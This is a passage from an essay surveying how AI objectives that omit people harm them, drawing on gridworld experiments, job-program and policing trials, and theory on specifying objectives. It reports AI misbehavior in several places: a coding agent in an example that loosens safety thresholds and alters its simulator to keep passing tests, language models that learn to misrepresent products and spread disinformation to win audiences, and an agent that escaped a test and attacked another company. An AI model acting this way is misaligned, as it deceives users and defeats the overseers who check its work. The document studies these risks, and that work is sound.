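| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both versions faced the same layouts, so the differences between the columns come from what the assistants learned to do. The differences in the first two rows could be chance, but those in the last two are far too large for that. If every gain to the user required a loss to the bystander, all eight rates should be near 100%, but only one is.

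Giving the empowerment-maximizing assistant more ability reduced harm. When it could move any box instead of only those beside it, the rate fell from 56% to 31%. The researchers suspect that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to pick one that gets in the bystander's way. The goal-pursuing assistant's rate fell only from 61% to 58%.

### Freezing, blocking and leaving alone

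The 96% comes from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three time steps at any time. The goal-pursuing assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other version estimates the user's empowerment by assuming that everyone else moves at random, so it already expects such movement from the bystander and has less reason to stop it.

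The 27% may also be low because the random reference assistant in that row is easier to beat than an assistant that does nothing. The random assistant can freeze people too, and presumably sometimes does.

Assistants with weaker abilities harmed the bystander in other ways. One that could only push boxes shoved some toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. It did this when maximizing the user's empowerment but not when pursuing the user's goal, so neither objective is safer in every layout. An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow gap and stood in it.

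In another layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it learned to leave it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The researchers call this disempowerment by omission. The bystander is worse off than with the reference assistant, which acts randomly and may move the box by accident, but no worse off than with no assistant.

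The earlier test of switching the agent off separates these cases. A frozen bystander could move again at once, so the freezing is extraction, while the bystander in the corner would stay stuck, so that case is neglect. The table's percentages combine the two. They show how often a bystander did worse than it would have with a randomly acting assistant, not how often an assistant left somebody worse off than before it came.

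The rates also depend on how the researchers built the grids. Their generator boxes the user in at the start so that the user needs help, and 25 squares leave three agents little room to avoid each other. A delivery robot on a wide sidewalk would presumably do this kind of harm less often. The simulated bystander also never adapts, whereas a person who kept getting blocked might complain or go another way.

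### Putting the bystander on the list

Yang and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, which was to add the bystander to the objective:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \big(J_U(\pi_A) + J_B(\pi_A)\big)$$

The joint objective is a stakeholder vector with two entries, the user's empowerment and the bystander's, and it aggregates them with a plain sum. In 106 of 110 further layouts, where a person has to pick up a key before entering the goal, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

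Listing the bystander therefore helped in about half the cases where it was needed. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander scored significantly more points than with the user-only assistant, but the user scored significantly fewer. The researchers report the directions of these changes but not their sizes, so it's unclear whether the pair's combined score went up. In one layout they plot in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

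They see two obstacles to using the joint objective more widely. Nobody can say what the right weights are, and with several bystanders the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

The main gap in this evidence on displacement is that the objective included both people in the grid. The user was worse off, but this was a loss that the objective included and permitted. Adding a second bystander, whom the researchers tracked but the assistant ignored, would have shown whether the assistant moves boxes out of one person's way and into another's, which could easily happen on a 5×5 grid.

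### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied an objective that left out the truth, rather than a person as in the grids. El and Zou trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

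After training, another model checked the messages for problems the training had never scored, such as false product claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models' messages equally.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
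| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged unsafe behavior more often on social media. Across both training methods, problems increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which won more often and contained less disinformation.

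One of the trained models described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, but the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, but the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

Two of the paper's best-known results combine figures from different training methods or models. El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. One training method gained 6.3 points and raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while another gained 5.9 points and raised it by 14.0%. Their headline for elections combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media headline describes a single model, which gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 188.6%.

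These percentages are also relative to low starting points. Each test covered 1,024 items, so Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 13, and its false social media posts from about 17 to about 49. The increase in false posts is hard to dismiss, but the increase in misleading pitches could easily be noise.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, win rates still rose, and so did misrepresentation (by 18% on average) and populism (by 19%). Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The audience's tastes evidently affect which kinds of misbehavior a model learns.

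Human readers shown pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate in simulation. But they only said which description made them more likely to buy. They didn't buy the products, so they couldn't check the claims against them. El and Zou point out that real customers might punish invented claims.

The experiment counts misleading messages but doesn't measure losses to people. Customers are the people most at risk, and the objective already includes them through their choices. It doesn't account for whether those choices rest on accurate information, so this is an omitted harm to a listed party. Some of the harm also came with almost no gain. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point.

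Newer work studies language models acting as agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents did each other favors that caused harm downstream, and that the harm rate stayed near 45% when the agents had to route requests through an administrator. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies agents that protect their users too little. In a rental negotiation, for instance, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget. Training an agent to keep the budget private deprives the landlord of a bargaining advantage, but few people would call that a harm. Someone therefore still has to judge whether an outsider had a claim to what they lost before a measured loss can count as a harm.

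### Job seekers outside the program

The French government ran something close to the missing three-person experiment, with real people and no AI. In 2007 it began paying private agencies to find stable jobs for young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. An agency earned 25% of its fee for enrolling a client, 40% when the client signed a job contract for more than six months, and 35% if the client was still employed six months later. The fee did not depend on what happened to other job seekers.

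In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomized the program in two stages. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers who would get an offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals would get one. This gave them two comparison groups: people without an offer in areas where others had one, and people in areas where nobody had an offer.

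Eight months later, among people who had started without a job, those offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than their neighbors who weren't offered it. But those neighbors were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than similar people in areas without the program. Compared with people in those areas, those offered the program were only 0.3 points more likely to have long-term work, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

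So most of the apparent benefit was a loss to the comparison group. The same error could occur in a test of an AI system. Suppose a delivery company tries new software on one of two streets that each get 10 deliveries an hour. The software draws robots away from the other street, so the test street now gets 12 deliveries an hour and the other gets 8. Comparing the two streets shows a gain of 4, although the total is still 20.

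Only 43% of the unemployed people offered the program took part. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found long-term jobs because of the program. But there were also about 2,300 others in the same areas for every 1,000 participants, and about 48 of them missed out on long-term jobs because of it. On these figures, the program moved harm to other people without reducing the total. The estimates are rough, however. The loss to neighbors is significant only at the 10% level, and the net effect could be zero or somewhat positive.

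By 12 months, the differences had disappeared. The program mostly helped some people find work a little sooner while others waited a little longer. The longer wait harms people without an income, but much less than never finding a job would.

Losses also varied widely around the average. In areas with high unemployment, among people who were looking for work after the 2008 recession began, the neighbors' loss was 7.7 points. Elsewhere it was 0.9 points, an estimate consistent with zero. Men without an offer lost 4.3 points and women 1.0, a difference that the researchers didn't expect and couldn't fully explain. They also expected larger losses in areas where more people got offers, but the data were too noisy to show this.

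Even this study covered only eligible graduates, who made up about 19% of young job seekers on average. It had no usable data on the other 81%, who may also have lost jobs to participants. There is some evidence that they did. In occupations where graduates compete mostly with each other, neighbors' losses of fixed-term contracts were about three times as large as in the whole sample. In other occupations, the same losses may have been spread over many people who were not surveyed. But this evidence is weak, because the pattern doesn't appear when long-term jobs of all kinds are counted.

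### Crime around the corner

Concentrating police patrols on a city's worst streets could also either prevent crime or send it elsewhere. According to J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary from a research network that specializes in randomized trials, 2% of Bogotá's street segments (the stretches of street between two intersections) accounted for all its homicides between 2012 and September 2015.

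For *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with the city on 1,919 street segments that had security problems. They randomly assigned some segments to eight months of extra police patrols, cleanup and better lighting, or both. Police nearly doubled their patrols on 756 segments, from 92 minutes a day to about 169. City crews cleaned up and improved lighting on 201 segments, 75 of which also got the extra patrols. The researchers tracked reported crime on all 1,919 segments and on 77,848 others within 250 meters.

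The city hired no extra officers, so the added patrol time had to come from other streets. Each patrol area had about 130 street segments, and officers doubled their time on two of them, so each of the others lost little more than a minute a day. If crime rose nearby, it was more likely because offenders moved there than because those streets lost patrol time.

The researchers estimate that the program prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the data do rule out a large citywide benefit. The 2019 analysis excludes a reduction of more than 2–3%, and the version that Blattman, Green and colleagues published in 2021 excludes one of more than 2%.

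Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 citywide, while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. The fall in violent crime could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of crime probably isn't. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who meets a patrol can steal on the next street, while someone about to start a fight may calm down before getting there.

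A count of crimes would therefore make the program look harmful, but most people would accept many phone thefts to prevent one murder. Whether the harm grew or shrank depends on the weight given to each type of crime, just as it depends on the weight given to each stakeholder in a stakeholder vector.

#### Reviews that found the opposite

Most earlier research on concentrated policing was more encouraging. Blattman and colleagues describe two systematic reviews, mainly of studies in the United States, which concluded that crime does not simply move nearby and that neighboring streets tend to benefit. Another review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, likewise reports that "crime displacement is rarely total". A broad review of 102 interventions found signs of nearby benefits in a quarter and signs of nearby harm in another quarter.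 When Blattman and colleagues looked only at the nine stronger studies of concentrated policing, six pointed to benefits and three to harm.

Bogotá may be different, but the earlier studies were also poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. Their median size was under 30 targeted places per group, and many measured crime only one or two blocks away or waited to measure it until the extra policing had ended. If Bogotá had about 800 more crimes while its treated streets had 100 fewer, its other streets had about 900 more. Spread over the 77,848 nearby street segments, that is one extra crime for every 86 segments in eight months, which a study with 30 hot spots would have almost no chance of detecting.

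The same arithmetic applies to any objective whose unlisted parties greatly outnumber the listed ones. If a robot service saves each of 1,000 customers ten minutes a week and takes ten seconds a week from each of 100,000 other people, the losses exceed the gains by about 6,700 minutes a week. But every customer notices the benefit, and hardly any of the others would think to complain about ten seconds.

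### When losses move and when gains spread

The French results fit a simple economic model. If employers create more jobs whenever more people search effectively, one person's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chances. If each additional worker is worth less to an employer than the last, the number of jobs doesn't keep up, and people who search harder partly take jobs from those who don't. The loss to others should be largest when jobs are scarcest, as Crépon and colleagues found. Jobs are the shared resource here, and play the same role as the budget in the proofs about unlisted parties. The evidence from other countries is mixed. A study of a British program for unemployed young people found no significant effect on outsiders, while a Danish study found signs of a substantial loss to them.

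Whether crime moves elsewhere also depends on how offenders respond to enforcement. Displacement is likely when they have a lasting motive and somewhere else to go. Drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased. In an Indian experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints, drivers took other routes. *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, a guide to such studies from the research network EGAP, attributes this to drivers learning where the checkpoints were.

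Whatever protects the listed party can also protect people nearby. A patrol can discourage a fight whether or not the people involved live on a listed street. A robot that slows down for listed pedestrians will also slow down for unlisted ones if it can't tell them apart. Better recognition could remove that protection if the robot learned to save time by slowing down only for listed pedestrians.

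The employment study carries over to AI most directly. If software helped some graduates write better applications, the others would face the same competition for jobs as if a person had done the coaching. The Bogotá evidence is more relevant to systems that guard against other people's behavior. For example, a fraud detector that protects one bank's customers could send fraudsters to another bank, even though the detector takes nothing from anyone. The grid experiments can't show this kind of harm because their users and bystanders follow fixed rules.

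The sizes of these effects don't carry over to trained agents. The French counselors and the Bogotá police worked within professional rules and had aims besides the one the researchers measured. A trained agent may pursue its objective much further, although the grids show that an agent with more abilities can do less harm if it has the right objective. None of these studies trained an agent on a list of several parties while tracking what happened to someone the list left out.

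Outside the laboratory, such tracking may be harder for AI than it was for job counseling. The French researchers knew which areas had the program, and the Bogotá team had crime records for every street. But people harmed by an AI agent often can't tell whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The company sees the requests but can't tell which account is behind them, and the firm that supplies the model can see the account but doesn't know about the damage.

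Something like this happened in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. Nobody connected the two until the companies' investigations met. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive text where an agent will read it, so that the model's supplier can search its logs for it and find the account. This would help a victim who has already noticed the harm, but not the 100,000 people who each lose ten seconds a week.

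## Whether the list can be completed or corrected in time

A designer who worries that her list leaves people out can try to complete it before the agent starts, but she would have to foresee every serious harm. She can also start with an incomplete list and revise it as problems appear, which requires somebody to notice the harm in time to undo it.

### How much a safe objective must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work out how much information a fixed objective must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, a class that includes a stakeholder vector with any aggregator. The designer writes the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to produce. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks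 the policy with the highest expected score.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and whose objective counts outages and passed tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The designer could rule out these tricks once she had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to rule out in advance.

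The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected result from a policy that reflects no information about the world or about what people want. For example, an untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do little harm. The primordial value, $\overline V$, is the best expected result from an objective that reflects no information about what people want, and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective could do far more damage than the untrained robot, because it might rearrange the world to get a high score. The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies between the two baselines, and any result below it counts as catastrophic.

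Let $r^*$ be what the designer really wants and $\hat r$ the objective she writes. Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the mutual information between them if the agent is to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\big)$$

The attainability $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The second factor measures how far the threshold exceeds the result of optimizing a random objective.

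A special case shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and only one in a million will turn out to be attainable. A random policy is safe 95% of the time, since clumsy behavior rarely achieves anything drastic. The designer wants the capable agent to be safe at least 90% of the time.

Imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose whichever outcome in that group has the highest score. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so she needs a safe outcome at the top of about 90% of them, whereas a random objective would put one at the top of 1%. The difference costs at least

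$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 5.5 \text{ bits}$$

per group, or 5.5 million bits in total. A list of 1,000 parties with a hundred 32-bit numbers to define each entry contains 3.2 million bits, so it would fall short. If people provide the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit, and they would have to make at least 5.5 million choices.

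Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% reduces the total to 2.3 million bits. Attainability affects the total much more. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the total rises a thousandfold, because the designer needs a contingency plan with far more alternatives.

Even then, 5.5 billion bits is less than 700 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues estimate far more for their coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to single out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If 1% of outcomes are safe, a few bits are enough, however long a full description would be. Singling out a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if fewer than one in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$ outcomes were safe. That may be true if almost every conceivable sequence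 of sensor readings is noise, but it is an additional assumption about the world.

### When one lesson covers many outcomes

Theorem 1 also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, an agent that learns it is bad for a robot to flatten a garden on Monday learns nothing about whether it is bad on Tuesday. A stakeholder vector can work only because real harms are more regular than this. One entry for damage to a garden covers every outcome in which a robot drives through it.

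Marklund and colleagues recognize this limit, and in Theorem 2 they consider an extreme form of generalization. They divide the outcomes into known clusters, so that all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The bound keeps its form, but it now depends on the probability that the agent can reach a cluster.

They argue that this probably doesn't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same environments, reaching the cluster is no easier than reaching one particular outcome, and the earlier example would still require 5.5 million bits. But if a cluster contains ten million outcomes and the attainability of each is independent of the others, at least one is almost certain to be attainable, and the bound drops to about 5.5 bits.

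The truth is presumably somewhere between the two cases, though for the harms on a stakeholder list it may be closer to the second. Some of the outcomes in which the sixth street's driveway stays clear include rain at noon, and others don't. The agent can't control the weather, so it may not be able to reach a given one of these outcomes, but it can reach one of them whatever the weather.

These outcomes don't all have the same reward, though, since a robot can keep off the driveway and still injure somebody on the sidewalk. Thirty harms that may or may not happen give about a billion combinations. The designer would have to specify a reward for each combination if the rewards were unrelated, but she needs only thirty weights if the harms simply add up. An additive list can therefore avoid most of the burden in the theorem, if she has thought of all thirty harms and described them well enough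 for the agent to recognize them. Theorem 2 doesn't include the work of describing them, because it assumes the clusters are known.

### Pursuing an incomplete list less hard

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent can do some good with very little information if it doesn't optimize too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Let $P_0$ be an even spread over the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment. The agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximize

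$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. The second term penalizes it for moving away from the even spread. Theorem 3 states that for any positive amount of information, however small, there is some objective and some pressure that beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the policies that looked equally good may really be better than others.

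Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good beforehand. Five hundred have a score of 0 and a true value of 0, and 499 have a score of 1 and a true value of 0.5. The last policy exploits an omission, which gives it a score of 3 and a true value of −1. With no pressure, the average true value is 0.25. At $\lambda=1$ it rises to 0.35 because the agent favors the 499 useful policies. At $\lambda=3$ it falls to −0.17. At $\lambda=5$ the agent almost always picks the harmful policy, and the average is −0.97.

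The designer can't learn from the theorem how much pressure is right. In the example, she would have to know the true values to see that a pressure of 1 is safe and 3 is not. The guarantee also covers only overall value, so an unlisted party can lose even at the best setting.

### What people and language models leave out

An additive list works only if somebody can name the harms, and the people who build or use a system may not be well placed to do so. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined real incidents and separated people who interact with a system from those who don't. Harms to autonomy were the most common kind, and in all but one case they affected someone other than the user. Only harms to reputation tended to affect users.

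Language models can easily list some of these outsiders. *ECHO* (2025) proposes a way to anticipate harm. In one of its examples, a model's list for an AI system that screens job candidates included the candidates' families and other companies in the industry. It is harder to tell how much such lists leave out.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compared risk lists from people and language models. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners had named 244 risks of a companion chatbot. The researchers then had language models play stakeholders, starting with roles such as developer, user and regulator. They asked the model in each role who else the chatbot would affect or who had influence over it. This added roles such as parent, and the model in that role named the risk that a child would rely on the chatbot too much to develop real friendships.

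Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched any that the models produced. The real overlap may be somewhat higher, because the researchers compared each practitioner's risk with only the five most similar model-generated ones. Still, a company that used the models alone would probably have missed about half of what the practitioners thought of. The comparison doesn't show how much the practitioners missed.

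In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) studied four products, from a companion chatbot to a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. They had models, 42 experts and 42 laypeople trace the consequences of each product through three rounds. The people, some of whom had AI help, named 13–33 risks per product. A smaller share of their risks than of the models' were systemic, meaning that they would spread widely through society. But seven leaders in relevant fields added 19 new risks when they reviewed 85 of the models'.

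Running the same model repeatedly does not reliably fill such gaps. Fröhling and colleagues found that new risks and benefits mostly stopped appearing after about 20 runs, yet environmental effects were almost entirely absent from the consequences listed by all three models they tested. A designer could easily mistake a list that has stopped growing for a complete one.

An older test found similar omissions. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, wrote a reference list of 12 stakeholders for a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. Over 25 attempts, ChatGPT-3.5 named an average of about seven, and the selection varied between attempts. It always found NASA's administration and the mission's operations staff, but it was poor at recognizing external systems and environmental factors, even though the prompt asked for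 environments. Current models are much more capable, so the average is out of date, but the pattern is still worth checking for because animals and ecosystems are among the parties that can't complain later if they are left out.

The risks people identify also depend on the list they start from. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, a starting list of risks. The five teams given the practitioners' list named 15.6 risks on average, and the six given the models' list named 21.1. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later, indirect ones. The teams with the models' list named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4) but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5). The sample is small, but the result suggests that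 a designer's first draft can narrow the range of harms a later consultation finds.

AI help may also be weaker where expertise matters most. In ten workshops with 54 participants, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*) found that AI help improved assessments of a companion chatbot but did little to improve those of a system that allocates donated kidneys.

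Affected people can supply knowledge that practitioners and models lack. In the workshop behind *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer participants recognized biases in a mental health chatbot's training data because they knew how it feels when a clinician treats their identity as an illness. In all four of the workshop's case studies, participants traced the most significant harms to decisions developers made before building the model. Developers typically consult affected communities only after a system is in use, when those decisions are hard to change.

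None of these studies can measure what fraction of all harms a list covers, because nobody knows the total. A designer could estimate the total the way ecologists estimate animal populations. If one team names 50 harms, another names 40, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. The teams have named 70 between them, so about 30 are missing. This method assumes that the teams work independently and that each team is equally likely to name any given harm. If both overlook environmental harms, the estimate will be too low.

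### Revising the list while the agent runs

An incomplete first list matters less if people can correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of shared resources to allow corrections. At regular intervals, a human looks at the state of the world and either keeps the current list, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Without further assumptions, the human can guarantee no loss only by switching the agent off immediately. Otherwise, the agent could take an enormous amount from an unlisted party to give a listed one a tiny gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from an unlisted party only what it needs to help a listed one. They also define the sensitivity of party $i$:

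$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

A party's sensitivity is how much true utility rises when the agent spends a little more of the shared resource on that party. Theorem 3 of the paper states that if the list consists of the parties with the highest sensitivities, any efficient improvement in the objective also improves true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state.

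Suppose the four parties share the earlier budget of 100 units, where a party with welfare $s_i$ uses $s_i^2$ units, but start at 2, 4, 4 and 8, for a total of 18. Each party's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so the worst-off party has the highest. If the list has room for only one party, the human should choose that one. Raising its welfare from 2 to 3 takes 5 units. The total rises whether those units come from the party at 8, which loses about 0.3, or from a party at 4, which loses about 0.7.

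If nobody changes the list, the agent will eventually give the listed party 10 and leave the others with nothing. In Proposition 4, the human therefore updates the list at every review. Each step improves true utility if the agent changes the world slowly enough to stay within the safe area between reviews. The guarantee ends when the last party on the list and the first one off it have the same sensitivity. In the example, this can happen early. If the agent takes only from one of the parties at 4, that party and the listed one both reach 3.2 when the total is just 18.3.

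In Proposition 5, the agent reaches the best possible state under an additional condition. At each step, the human lists the parties with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the agent keeps everyone else's welfare constant.

| Step | Parties listed | Welfare of the four parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2, 4, 4, 8 | 18 |
| 1 | First and fourth | 5.8, 4, 4, 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | First and second | 5, 5, 4, 5.8 | 19.8 |
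| 3 | Third and fourth | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

The agent never has more than two parties on its list, but the human has to know how all four are doing at every step and how much each would gain from a little more. So the method still needs a complete list, which the human keeps and gives to the agent a small part at a time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not interfere with the human's ability to change the objective.

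Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. Here, they would have to be able to measure every party's welfare, since any party might be the next to go on the list. They would also have to measure true utility to compare sensitivities, and it is hard to keep the remaining parties' welfare constant if nobody can measure it. The result also relies on the compactness assumption, which Neth rejects.

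### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a weaker method, which he calls chill optimization. People build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimize it, stop it when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The method prevents a long decline, but it may never reach the best state, and it can leave things worse than at the start because true utility may fall immediately.

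Neth points out several difficulties. The damage may appear only after a delay. When things get worse, the cause may be a natural disaster or someone else's hostile behavior, and the agent may even be helping. People may have legal or institutional reasons to keep going. An AI system might also resist being switched off, although he thinks that problem is easier to solve than finding the best proxy for every state.

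How much an unlisted party loses depends largely on how small a decline in the parties' combined total people can detect. Suppose all four parties start at 4, three are listed, and the agent uses the 36 spare units first. The total rises to 19.9, then starts to fall once the agent takes from the fourth party. Stopping the agent just before that point would leave the fourth party at 4. Somebody who could detect only a drop of 1 or more in the total would let the fourth party fall to 1.9.

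In the earlier example, where 99 of 100 parties are listed, the unlisted party's fall from 4 to 0 lowers the total by only half a percent from its peak, so anyone who watched only the total would probably never stop the agent.

### Hearing from people who are not on the list

Neth's method would protect unlisted parties better if people stopped the agent when they learned of a serious individual loss. But the company doesn't measure the agent's effects on unlisted parties, so it usually has to hear about a loss from them. The injured person has to notice the loss, connect it to the agent, find somewhere to report it and persuade somebody to act before the loss becomes permanent. A resident who can't get out of her driveway may manage this in a morning. Somebody whose hearing slowly gets worse may not notice for years, and by then correcting the list won't restore their hearing.

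Problems that affect small groups can take much longer to be investigated. Suppose each affected person has a 2% chance of reporting a problem in any month, and the company investigates after ten reports. If the problem affects 1,000 people, the tenth report should arrive in about two weeks. If it affects five people, the tenth report will take more than eight years on average. Investigating every report would help the five, but the company would then spend much of its time on complaints unrelated to the agent.

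Companies can also look for harm without waiting for formal complaints. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used language models to gather people's accounts of AI harms from Reddit. It acknowledges that people outside that community are underrepresented, and that researchers with other commitments might have chosen different categories. Such a search can find a harm that no designer thought of, but only if somebody has recognized it and written about it somewhere the company searches.

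Marklund and colleagues also favor updating the objective during use. The designer can give feedback, the agent can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can infer what she wants from its surroundings. All three methods are meant to teach the agent the designer's preferences. They let a resident of the sixth street influence the agent only if the designer hears about the resident's loss and cares about it, or if the agent can work out that the designer would care.

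The agent therefore has to change the world more slowly to protect unlisted parties than to protect listed ones. A company that records delivery times can see a problem on a listed street the next day. If complaints from other streets take two months to reach it and the agent revises its routes every night, the agent can make about 60 revisions before the first correction. The company could try each major change on a few streets and survey everyone who lives nearby before extending it to others. This delays the benefits to customers and doesn't prevent the first permanent injury, but it limits how many people suffer one before the company changes the list.

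## Penalizing change instead of listing victims

A designer who can't name everyone her robot might hurt could instead train it to change as little as possible while it does its job. If the robot leaves flower beds, fences and driveways as it found them, their owners keep what they had, whether or not the designer listed those owners.

Unrequested changes are a practical problem for today's software agents. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong on a computer, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart, and recommends a separate search through the agent's actions for side effects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks as small as completing one function, and the worst agent made unintended changes to the code in 59% of cases.

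### Putting a price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state we compare it with. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize that distance. The designer has to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the weight, but she doesn't have to list any victims.

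A penalty discourages changes without forbidding them, so it can allow changes that the task requires. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, so a small penalty is enough to save the vase. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and it will still break them if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. A strict rule against irreversible changes would also save the vase, but it would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

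The delivery robot's choice works the same way. Say the route through the garden takes 10 minutes, the route around it takes 12, and each minute costs 1 point. If flattening the flowers counts once as a deviation of 1, the robot goes around for any $\beta$ above 2. Handing over the meal also changes the world, but it does so on both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### What to compare the world with

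The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes things. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using a grid where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which they call interference. Similarly, a delivery robot might block a resident's driveway to keep her car from leaving, since that would change the street from its starting state.

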